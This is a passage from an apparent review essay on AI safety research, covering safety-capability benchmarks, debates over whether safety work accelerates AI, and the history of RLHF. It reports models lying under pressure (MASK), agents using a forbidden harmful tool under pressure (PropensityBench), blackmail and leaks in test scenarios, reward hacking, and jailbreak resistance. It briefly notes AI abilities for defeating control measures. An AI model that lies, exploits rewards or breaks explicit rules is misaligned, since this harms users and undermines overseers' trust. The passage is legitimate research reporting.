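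*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Testers ask a model a factual question several times in a neutral way, for instance about the US poverty rate in 2020. If the answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. They then give the model a reason to misstate the fact, and count a lie if it contradicts its earlier answer. They score the belief's accuracy separately, so a model that is sincerely wrong counts as inaccurate but honest.

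Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty at −59.9%. The scoring could explain some of the negative correlation, because small models contradict themselves more often even without pressure, and a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying. Still, there was no sign that larger models were more honest. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The other cases were lies, evasions or responses from models without a clear belief.

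### Newer tests of what models do

Most of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing* consist of questions and answers. Later researchers have tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a job and two tools for doing it. The instructions forbade one tool and explained the harm it would cause. The other was safe but always returned an error. If a model kept using the safe tool, the testers sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about deadlines or lost revenue. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point. It ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked, models said more than 99% of the time that the forbidden tool was off limits, so this is another case in which models knew a rule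 but did not always follow it.

The correlation between safety on this test and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was only about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability and this kind of safety are largely separate. However, a standard calculation for 12 models gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to +0.6, so a moderately strong link in either direction is possible. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability. The safety ranking also depends on details of the test. When the testers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, o4-mini's propensity score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

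Wang, Han and colleagues published a more careful audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, in July 2026. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge, using the same procedure for every model. They also measured three outcomes outside the benchmarks: success at customer-service tasks, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and how often a model avoided blackmailing someone or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios.

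More capable models were better at customer service (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (about −0.45 across 21 models). When Wang and colleagues added 19 more models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the relationship may not have changed at all. The larger sample gives little reason to think that capability reliably makes models better or worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks.

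A small sample had already misled Wang and colleagues once. Two of their safety scores seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Other 2026 evidence is mixed. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 realistic scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty, refusing to manipulate users and accepting correction. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, this factor correlated with capability at 0.72. That is high by Ren and colleagues'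 standards. But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to attacks, and in several model families the larger models were less safe.

These results are compatible if different behaviours depend on capability to different degrees. In some of Petrova and Burden's long conversations, a model has to notice that a user is slowly leading it astray, and intelligence probably helps with that. In PropensityBench, the model has already received an explicit warning and only has to obey it.

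A capabilities correlation also depends on which models are included. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on requests for advice from people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as stateless people who risk detention if they contact the police. It reports that stronger models gave more usable advice without consistently giving safer advice. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, for example, raised the usability score from 2.92 to 3.63 out of 5, while the safety score fell from 2.95 to 2.86. Yet across all 15 models, the published usability and safety scores have a rank correlation of about 0.87. Among the eight models with the most usable advice, it is only about 0.2. Usability isn't the same as general capability, but including a few very weak models can likewise produce a high capabilities correlation even when the correlation is weak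 among the models people are choosing between.

### Comparing models and changing one

A capabilities correlation compares existing models, while a researcher with a new method wants to know what applying it will do. Suppose engineers retrain model C from the invented example to unlearn popular myths. Its myth quiz score rises from 40 to 70, and its mathematics and reading scores stay the same. This is a pure safety gain by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. Yet C moves past only B and D on the quiz, which still ranks the models almost in order of capability, and the correlation stays at 0.9. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that work on the property must raise capability.

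Experiments confirm that researchers can change a model's honesty directly. In the MASK research, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, and adjusting their internal representations raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains from adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. The best of its three methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on the MASK test from 53.6% to 81.2%. Knowing whether any of these methods improves the safety-capabilities balance also requires measuring the model's general performance before and after.

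Correlations across models are also hard to interpret because the same companies tend to invest in both capability and safety. Petrova and Burden say that their general factor could arise because developers train for many kinds of good behaviour at once. Their rankings fit that explanation fairly well, with all three Anthropic models in the top four and all three Mistral models at the bottom. The largest Mistral model ranks last.

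Wang and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, the link between capability and safety was sometimes positive, sometimes negative, and close to zero on average. After they adjusted for capability, which developer made a model still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. These results make it much less plausible that safety follows automatically from capability, though they don't prove that developers' training choices caused the differences.

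### Bad tests with low correlations

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low capabilities correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A useless benchmark that gave every model a random number would have a correlation of about zero.

R-Judge, one of the tests in Wang and colleagues' audit, shows how a score can mislead. A model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*). For R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 and beats five of the 21 models. The correlation with capabilities also depends on the metric. F1 correlated with one of the knowledge tests at 0.76, but the share of safe records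 that a model correctly labelled safe correlated with it at only 0.16, so someone could make R-Judge look independent of capability by reporting only the second number.

A safety score may not measure the model's own behavior. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because filters blocked the harmful requests before they reached the models. Such filters do protect users, but the scores don't show how the models would have responded.

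Safety also probably isn't a single property that can be correlated with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. One of these, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to the ability measured by TruthfulQA. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that firmly refuse harmful requests can score poorly on content moderation tests because they write little for the moderation software to flag. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) swapped scoring methods among five popular benchmarks and found that the scoring method affected results more than the questions did. A single correlation between "safety" and capability can therefore hide several different relationships.

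### Safety that comes with capability

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property reliably improves as models get more capable, safety researchers should leave it alone and work on problems that will persist or get worse. This is the previous section's argument about by-product safety, but based on measured correlations instead of a guess about what companies will do.

The advice is sensible for many problems, but a rank correlation only describes the order of the models, not how good the best one is. In the invented example, model E comes first on the myth quiz but still gets a quarter of the answers wrong. Even when the correlation is near 100%, every model could be far too unreliable for its intended job.

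A property can also matter for safety because it depends on capability. A household robot that understands medicines better is less likely to mix them up, and its owner has no reason to care whether the improvement would count as safetywashing in a research paper. The robot may learn this anyway once its maker installs a more capable model, but researchers who leave the problem to that model are relying on it to arrive before owners start trusting the robot with their medicines.

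## How much safety research speeds up AI progress

Two years of safety progress may be worth a few weeks of extra capability progress, but the side effects of safety research may not be that small. Christiano made a rough estimate for the field as a whole and concluded that they usually are. He says many other safety researchers would put one of his numbers ten or even a hundred times higher.

### Christiano's estimate

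The estimate uses three quantities:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capability as a side effect, compared with how much they would speed it up by working on it directly.
- *C* is how much worse it is to speed up capability by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month.

Suppose that all AI researchers, working on capability for a month, would produce one month of capability progress, and that safety researchers would contribute *A* months of that. When they work on safety instead, they produce one month of safety progress and, as a side effect, *B* times as much capability progress as they would have by working on it directly, or *A* × *B* months. If a month of capability progress does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the ratio of harm to benefit is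 *A* × *B* × *C*.

Christiano guessed that *A* is 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research, that *B* is about 10%, and that *C* is about 10. The harm is then 1% or 10% of the benefit. With *C* fixed at 10, higher values of *B* give very different answers:

| | *B* = 10% | *B* = 1 | *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| *A* = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

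At 100%, the harm cancels the whole benefit. Christiano agreed that side effects would be worth thinking about if *B* were 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10. But the bottom-right figure is hard to believe as an average, because it implies that safety researchers unintentionally add as much to capability as the entire field's deliberate work does.

*C* depends on what else people are doing to prepare. If AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of safety research and a month of work on laws, treaties and defences. If there were ten equally useful kinds of preparation, the loss would be ten times as large as losing a month of safety research alone. Christiano thought *C* had been much lower when hardly anyone was preparing, and he expected it to rise as the world responded to AI.

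He also thought the simple model overstates the harm because it treats capability research as the only thing that brings advanced AI closer. He put its share below 30%, with the rest coming from factors such as more computing power, experience with products and a larger skilled workforce. This correction turns 10% into 3% and 1% into 0.3%, and his personal estimate was about 1%. In another discussion he guessed that adding 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. The two corrections partly overlap, so applying both in full would be wrong.

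The model rests on the assumption that safety research makes AI safer. If most of it achieves little, the harm could outweigh the benefit even when *B* is small. Christiano suspected that many people who call a project harmful on balance mainly doubt that it helps, and he thought they should argue that point directly.

### The cost of avoiding side effects

Christiano wants unsafe AI to be developed more slowly, and if two topics were otherwise equal, he would choose the one with smaller side effects. But he thought that ruling out every topic that might help capability would greatly harm safety research. If safety researchers abandoned 30% of their topics, the people working on them would crowd into the other 70%, where they would duplicate each other's work and pursue weaker ideas. He guessed that this would be at least two to four times worse than cutting all safety work by 30%. The top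 of that range can't be literally true, since a loss four times as large as 30% would exceed the field's entire output.

Even a loss of 30% sets a high bar. If the abandoned topics caused all the side effects, abandoning them would help only if *A* × *B* × *C* were above 0.3. With *C* at 10, *B* would have to be above 0.3 if safety researchers are a tenth of the field, or above 3 if they are a hundredth. A loss of 60% would double these thresholds. A critic who puts *B* at 1 could therefore reasonably favour avoiding the topics if safety researchers are a tenth of the field, but not if they are a hundredth.

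Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside recommend the stricter policy of keeping side effects on general capabilities as close to zero as possible. Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but he thought researchers would apply that standard badly because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, have incentives to make models more capable, and can usually persuade themselves that a project is worthwhile. A rule against measurable capability gains is harder to interpret loosely, particularly if many people who care less about existential risk join the field.

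The policy is practical if there is plenty of safety work that doesn't speed up AI progress, and Hendrycks and Woodside counted more than a dozen such lines of research. For example, they noted that almost no paper on robustness to deliberately misleading inputs had made models more accurate on ordinary ones. Christiano replied that unreliability is a major obstacle to selling AI, so robustness research that works in practice will make products more valuable.

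This dispute is partly about definitions, since Hendrycks's measure of general capability excludes commercial value, which Christiano counted. The same robustness method could have a *B* of nearly zero by Hendrycks's measure and a substantial *B* if commercial value is included. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that safer systems are more likely to be deployed, but considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capability.

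Christiano instead proposed subtracting the harm from the benefit. He would prefer ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress to a single unit of safety progress with no side effects, where a unit is whatever takes a given amount of labour to discover. Because the safety field is smaller, each unit of labour advances it proportionally more than it would advance capability. By his figures, a unit of capability progress therefore does *A* × *C* times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good. That is between 0.1 and 1, so the larger project has a net benefit of at least nine units, compared with one for the smaller project. The comparison is only as accurate as the researcher's estimate of the ten units, which Hendrycks didn't trust.

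### Whether small gains compound

Christiano made a related defence of work on RLHF, arguing that the incidental capability progress was small and that others would have made it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the safety company Conjecture, replied that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning and that the market put little pressure on them before ChatGPT, so even an obvious idea could go unused. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. A small group of people around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew the technique for a few years before it spread. AI companies then began training models to reason this way.

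Conjecture also argued that a small gain can have large effects later because progress compounds. Suppose capability *K* grows exponentially, so that d*K*/d*t* = *gK*. A discovery that raises *K* by a fraction *x* brings every later level forward by ln(1 + *x*)/*g*. If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain brings every later level, including a dangerous one, forward by about five days, even though the absolute difference in capability with and without the discovery keeps growing.

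Rohin Shah made this point in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He also objected to its graph, in which the supposedly small gain amounted to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture responded that the graph was only an illustration, and that a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment will have produced much more than that after ten years of 20% growth.

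The investment example fits better than the graph if the discovery changes the growth rate. If a dangerous system is ten years away and a discovery makes progress 1% faster throughout, the system arrives about five weeks sooner instead of five days. Another commenter suggested early gains might also matter more if growth is faster than exponential. So a result that permanently attracts money or talent is more worrying than one that improves the current model by the same amount. If the money would have come a few months later anyway, most of the difference disappears.

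Conjecture also worried that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher ignored them. Christiano's estimate already allows for this, because *A* × *B* is the combined effect of all safety researchers if none of them worries about capability.

Conjecture wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capability for the sake of safety, because investors, conferences and the press all reward capability, and any single group can go ahead without the others' agreement. Shah answered that most of these rewards had not affected him at the two places where he had worked on alignment. He added that many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger and face social pressure not to. Both sides were describing their own workplaces, and incentives may differ a lot between a start-up looking for investors and a university group.

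### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that a month of capability progress can outweigh far more than ten months' worth of safety research. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagined that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which adding people can't speed up because each step depends on the one before.

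If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces. But if some safety research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work and also brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives after 24 years, before anyone has finished the long pieces, and the research has made the situation worse. Soares thought that people who boast of two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress were often making this trade.

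The example is extreme because AGI arrives so close to the 25-year mark. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm in this model. Nobody knows the date, so the harm from acceleration depends on the chance that it makes AGI arrive before the safety work is finished. For example, if AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in each year around the 25-year mark, speeding it up by one month lowers the chance of finishing in time by about a third of a percentage point. That is a serious loss for one month of acceleration, and no amount of parallel research would make up for it.

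Soares expected theory to be the slow part. He pointed to general relativity and modern algebraic geometry, each of which he thought took someone years of rebuilding basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on flawed ideas before anyone can replace them. He had also tried several times, without success, to get leading alignment researchers to work together on a single approach. The work of observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

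Christiano disagreed, saying Soares had offered no real evidence. A commenter noted that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up a great deal when a country assigns many people to it during a war. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, because researchers don't know what a solution would involve even in principle. Soares's argument is much weaker for someone who expects ordinary engineering to be enough to solve alignment.

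In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) partly disputes the other half of the argument, which is that capability research doesn't have the same bottleneck. Computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, but not without limit.

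If both fields have serial bottlenecks, how much a safety result brings AGI forward depends on which step of capability research it helps. Giving developers one more idea to test may hardly change the date, because they already have more ideas than they can try. The same amount of help with a step that everything else is waiting for could bring AGI forward by almost the full time saved. A single value of *B* averages over both cases.

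### A few very large spillovers

An average can also be misleading if nearly all the acceleration comes from a handful of results. Imagine 1,000 safety papers, of which 999 have no effect on capability and one brings AGI three months closer. The average acceleration is about two hours per paper. Someone who examined 50 of the papers at random would have a 95% chance of missing that one, and would probably conclude that safety research doesn't speed up AI progress.

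Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't come out of safety research, but it shows how large an effect a single technique can have. In *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that training models to produce long chains of thought has probably sped up general AI progress. The 2026 essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* uses the example to warn against improving models' philosophical reasoning so that they can help with alignment. Getting a model to "think step by step" looked like a modest way to draw out abilities it already had, but it worked across many subjects and helped inspire a new kind of training.

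One commenter on the essay thought this was an exception. He had heard from capability researchers that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far, and that a philosophy dataset would be too different from customers' tasks to help much. He also argued that companies already work so hard on general abilities that outsiders can add little. He worried more about abilities that companies aren't trying to improve but that would help an AI system seize power, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. *B* doesn't capture those abilities because it measures only the overall speed of progress.

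OpenAI's scaling research is probably the most important disputed case. Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, have said the work took place within a safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. One reason for it was that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Christiano thought that if safety researchers had accelerated AI much, it was almost entirely by persuading the field to spend money on larger models sooner, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3. But he called this a deliberate capability advance by people who cared about safety, rather than a side effect. Counting it as safety research would make *B* much larger. His classification is reasonable for someone choosing an ordinary safety project today, but it would be misleading in a history of how the safety community has affected AI progress.

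If large spillovers are rare, the best response is to identify the few dangerous projects in advance instead of abandoning whole topics. Soares's rule of thumb is that unusual research is unlikely to speed up AI but could do so by a lot, because nobody else is about to have the same idea, while mainstream research is more likely to speed it up a little.

### Interpretability and new architectures

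Interpretability is useful for safety. Amodei has argued that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to find firm evidence of deception or power-seeking and to win support for addressing those risks. But engineers who understand how a model works may also be able to build a better one.

The best-documented example is H3, a language-model design from 2022. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models instead carry forward a running summary, so their computation grows much more slowly with length, but they had been worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, using two small tests related to interpretability research at Anthropic. Researchers there had argued that transformers learn from examples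 in a prompt largely by finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying what followed it. One test checked whether a model could recall the symbol that came after a marker, and the other whether it could remember several pairs of symbols.

Existing state-space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to have the abilities those models lacked. They also measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word in ordinary text (lower is better).

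| Model | Recall after a marker | Recall of pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

Interpretability clearly contributed to this result, but mainly by identifying the problem rather than the solution. Fu and colleagues describe the H3 layer as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an earlier form of attention that needs less computation. H3 was three points better than Gated State Spaces when neither model used attention, but only 0.2 points better when each had two attention layers. A developer could therefore have got most of the benefit of the best model by adding attention to the older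 design. Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster algorithm for running state-space models on modern chips, which didn't depend on the interpretability findings.

*Interpretability externalities case study* presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical, and reported that a follow-up design, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), drew on the same Anthropic research. A commenter replied that no advance of this kind had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. That now looks too dismissive, because Mamba, a later state-space design that Dao co-created, builds on H3, and the company AI21 has combined Mamba with attention in its commercial Jamba models. Still, Mamba is based only partly on H3, which itself drew only partly on interpretability research.

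Another commenter thought interpretability was probably harmful on balance, arguing that a general discovery about neural networks will help capability more than alignment because more people work on capability and it is easier. The commenter recommended studying models' values instead. A critic answered that another solution may add nothing if a problem already has many, while a single workable approach to a harder problem could be hugely valuable.

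Some recent work has the narrower aim that the commenter wanted. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. They used these vectors to spot training data that would strengthen an unwanted trait, and to stop a model from acquiring the trait during training. This use of interpretability in training has little obvious benefit for general reasoning, although customers will probably prefer the resulting model.

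A paper's influence on how people think is much harder to trace than a new architecture. In the comments on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, one person doubted that interpretability had yet made any major contribution to capability that wouldn't have happened anyway. Another replied that Olah's work had shaped many researchers' understanding of deep learning, and compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely helps the field even though nobody can trace a particular result to it. The first asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed capability researchers' intuitions a lot, and thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere. Counting papers could miss this kind of influence and so underestimate *B*, but nobody knows by how much.

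### Benchmarks that developers use

A benchmark built to track AI progress can also help developers improve AI. It gives engineers a target, and they can use its problems to train a model or to choose between versions of one.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raised this concern. The research group Epoch AI built it to measure AI progress, and OpenAI paid for it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company announced a high score for its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch held back a separate set of problems for independent testing.

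A developer that agrees not to train on the problems still benefits from them, because it can use private tests to decide which training methods work. But OpenAI had enough money to hire mathematicians itself, so Epoch probably gave it better problems somewhat sooner than it would have had otherwise. FrontierMath also measures capability, so we can't conclude much from it about benchmarks for honesty or power-seeking. Training on those benchmarks could make a model safer or merely teach it to pass the test.

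Safety evaluations can also spread ideas. A participant in one online discussion suggested that tests of GPT-4 by ARC Evals, a safety group, might have inspired the creators of AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals on its own. The participant guessed that this sped things up by a few weeks at most, since many others were already building similar tools.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

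The disagreement about *B* has lasted partly because nobody has measured *B*. Researchers could start by training the same model with and without a method that came from safety research, using the same computing power, and converting the difference in performance into time. For example, if the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every year, a method that saves 1% of it is worth about five days of progress. The comparison should include the best available substitute, as the results for Gated State Spaces with attention show. Researchers would also need to repeat it on large models, where many designs lose their advantage.

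They would also need to know how much later the idea would have appeared without the safety paper. AI companies could check dated internal records to see whether their staff had proposed or tested it before the paper came out. Doing this for many ideas would show whether the six-month delay that Krueger mentioned is typical.

To avoid missing rare spillovers, researchers could start with the largest capability advances of recent years and estimate how much each owed to safety research. A random sample of safety papers would still be useful for estimating the typical *B*. Together, the two methods could show that *B* is usually low but much higher on average, which would make both sides partly right.

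Trammell proposes an experiment to help measure crowding. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and record how much progress each group makes in the same time. If doubling the number of agents barely helps, a few extra capability ideas from safety researchers probably don't speed up the field much either, unless those ideas remove a bottleneck. Human researchers may crowd each other differently, so the result would be only a rough guide to *B*.

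## Reward learning from human feedback

Nobody has made these measurements for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the safety method with the most debated side effects, but its history is well documented. Researchers who worried about AI risk developed much of the method at OpenAI and DeepMind from 2017 onwards, and in 2022 it helped produce ChatGPT.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

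*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot's reward would have to be calculated from its sensor readings, and a simple formula usually leaves something out.

Formulas also measure the quality of language poorly. Researchers who trained models to summarise text often scored them with ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE matched human raters' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, the figure was about 50%, which is no better than chance.

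People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't define or demonstrate. But a reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to score. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. The network learning the task, called the policy, practises using the reward model's scores. Meanwhile, people judge a small sample of the policy's attempts, and the researchers keep retraining the reward model on those judgements.

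Raters choose between attempts instead of scoring them because they choose more consistently than they score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for scores out of ten and found that raters' standards drifted as the model changed.

To get rewards from choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by pairwise contests. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If *R*(*A*) is the total reward that the model predicts for clip *A*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers *A* to *B* is

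P(*A* over *B*) = exp *R*(*A*) / [exp *R*(*A*) + exp *R*(*B*)]

The loss, which training tries to make small, is −log P for the choice the rater actually made, added up over all the comparisons.

Suppose a household robot's reward model watches two clips of three steps each and predicts these rewards:

| Clip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: puts the letters on a shelf | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
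| *B*: sweeps the letters into the bin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The predicted chance that the owner prefers *A* is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 27%. The owner does prefer *A*, so the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.3. Training then raises the rewards for what happens in *A* and lowers those for what happens in *B*. If the totals become 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted chance rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.2. The predicted chance depends only on the gap between the totals, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

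Raters also make mistakes. If the reward model's totals for two clips differ by 10 and the rater clicks on the wrong one, the loss is about 10, and that single error can make the model much less accurate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. No choice then has a predicted probability below 5%, so one mistake can't add more than about 3 to the loss.

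### Keeping a language model near its starting point

A reward model is reliable only for text like the text that raters have compared. A language model in training can wander away from that range and find nonsense that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty, so that the model trains on

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, *r* is the reward model's score, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The original model gives the response with probability *ρ*, and the model in training gives it with probability *π*. If training makes a response 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with *β* at 0.1 the response loses about 0.46 points.

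The policy that maximises this adjusted reward gives each response with a probability proportional to *ρ* × exp(*r*/*β*). If the original model was equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model scores one a point higher, then with *β* at 1 the ideal policy gives that response 2.7 times as often as the other. With *β* at 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often, even if the reward model is wrong about which response is better.

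When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive text without penalizing it for straying from the original model's text, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English, while the researchers were asleep. The procedure can train a model equally well toward text that raters prefer or text they reject, and Stiennon and colleagues warned that someone could use it to make a model more manipulative.

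### From backflips to summaries

The 2017 experiments used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and usually chose one within five seconds. With 700 human choices per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward formula. Each game used 5,500 choices, and the results were mixed. One agent never got past the first level of Qbert, while another beat the standard agent at a driving game because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

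In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. There was no obvious formula for a backflip. Human feedback had also become affordable. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also found that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

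Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Raters chose the best of four continuations of a story. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for cheerful writing and 86% of the time for vivid description.

A model trained on 60,000 human choices between summaries learned to copy whole sentences out of the text. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but it is hard to believe that its summaries were that much better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did have some merit, since 26 of the 30 summaries they checked were accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But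 the model had learned to produce what raters rewarded, which was different from what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon and colleagues fixed this mainly by managing the raters better. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions and checked how often they agreed with the researchers. The agreement rate rose to 77%. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on these comparisons then beat the original human summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries did so in 43%. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries.

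"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested what happens when a model is trained too hard to maximize the score from a fixed reward model. The model's summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many things but was bad at following instructions. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Fortune (2022) that if someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang. The model had learned to continue text, and a list of similar requests is a plausible continuation.

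*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI named the result InstructGPT.

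Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that training GPT-3 had taken. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, alignment was a better investment than larger models.

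Some of InstructGPT's gains were clearly safety gains. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when prompted to produce toxic text it was much more toxic. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm.

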